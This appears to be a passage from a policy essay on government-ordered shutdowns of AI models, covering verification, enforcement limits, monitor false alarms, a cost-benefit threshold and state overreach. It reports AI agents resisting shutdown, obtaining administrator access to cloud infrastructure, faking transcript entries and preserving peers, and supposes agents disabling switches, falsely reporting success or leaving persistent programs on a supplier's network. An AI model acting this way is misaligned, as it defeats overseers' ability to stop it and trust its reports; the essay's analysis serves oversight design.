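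The developer checks that the order is genuine by calling the official back on a number agreed in advance. Otherwise anyone who could imitate an official could take the product offline. Engineers then refuse new requests, end the jobs in progress, cancel the agents' passwords and cut their network connections. They do this from outside the model because sending 40,000 stop messages would rely on the agents to obey when disobedience would be most harmful.

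Confirming that every copy has stopped takes longer than most people would expect. The program that assigns work to the developer's computers, called the scheduler, may list no running copies, but it tracks only the copies it started. The developer should compare its list with the cloud companies' records and with network traffic, and the supplier should confirm that the intrusions have ceased. If 39,990 of 40,000 copies are accounted for, the ten missing ones matter more than the 99.975% success rate. The order should not end until someone has decided what the developer must show before it restarts the agent.

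### Where a shutdown can fail

An order to shut down or withdraw a model binds a company, so it works only on copies the company can reach. In the example, an agent might have installed a program on the supplier's network that keeps running after every copy of the model has stopped. Thieves might also have taken the weights. An EU order would cover only the EU market, so the same model could keep running on a server in another country, or attack European firms from there.

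Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Officials could order the developer and the large hosting sites to stop offering downloads, which would slow the spread of new copies, but they could not find every computer that already holds one. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown reflected this limit by covering only copies in the developer's control. For open models, the decision to publish therefore matters most, and testing before release is far more useful than a shutdown power afterwards.

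**Services that depend on the model.** If a hospital uses the agent to schedule operations, stopping it at 3 a.m. may cause the harm that the order was supposed to prevent. Under the federal bill's option to slow a system down, officials could block new jobs, cut internet access and let hospitals finish what they had started. Exceptions must be prepared in advance, because nobody can compile a list of essential customers during an emergency. Customers who cannot tolerate an outage should have a second supplier or a manual procedure anyway, as the loss of Fable 5 on a Friday evening showed.

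Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 runs, so more than 99% of its alerts are false. A developer could reasonably let such a monitor pause single runs automatically, because each false alarm wastes only one run, but could not let every alert shut down the whole model.

Comparing the harm a shutdown is expected to prevent with the cost of the shutdown can help an official decide whether to order one. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause serious harm if it stays on, *H* the cost of that harm, *C* the cost of the shutdown and *s* the share of the danger that the shutdown removes. The official should act when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the shutdown costs $50 million, the harm would cost $1 billion and the shutdown is fully effective, the official should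 act at any probability above 5%. If half the danger comes from copies the shutdown cannot reach, the threshold rises to 10%. Officials will seldom know these numbers well, but an untested off switch is harder to justify using because it may remove less of the danger.

A model that ignores stop messages can't prevent an engineer from cutting its power, so the shutdown resistance found in experiments does not by itself make a legal order unenforceable. Resistance becomes a serious obstacle if the model can access the shutdown controls. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and some faked entries in their own transcripts. Agents with such access might disable a shutdown switch or falsely report that it had worked. The risk is greater if a developer uses AI agents to run its servers, because the agents carrying out a shutdown order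 may be copies of the model being shut down. The peer-preservation experiments give some reason not to rely on them. The switch and its records therefore need to be protected by credentials that no agent can obtain.

### State overreach and cost

The June directive is the best evidence that a government could overreach with such a power. A single letter, with no published reasons, removed a product from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. A government could use the same power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor, and claim that its reasons were secret. The concern is greater when a single state holds the power, because a Californian order could take a model away from people in Texas and France who had no vote on it.

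I don't think this defeats the case for a shutdown power, because the June order shows that governments will stop models with whatever law is available. A statute could at least limit them by requiring a written finding and the narrowest measure that would work, and by making an emergency order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Officials could withhold sensitive details from the public but would have to show them to the judge and the company. This process would take longer than sending a letter from the Commerce Department, but much less time than the EU's ordinary procedure.

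Cost is a weaker objection to requiring developers to prove they can shut down a model than to a legal power to order a shutdown. Large developers already need to turn products off for maintenance and security, and OpenAI is building automated shutdown without a law that requires it. A mistaken shutdown order is expensive, mostly for customers who did nothing wrong. Small developers might still struggle to follow procedures designed for OpenAI. The November report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies but, according to Lost Coast Outpost, would require only developers of large systems to demonstrate shutdown.

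A developer could demonstrate a shutdown without taking a whole product offline. It could stop every copy of the model in one region at a quiet hour, while an outside evaluator counted the copies still running and timed how long the last one took to stop. Customers would lose a few minutes of service, and the developer would learn which copies its engineers had missed.
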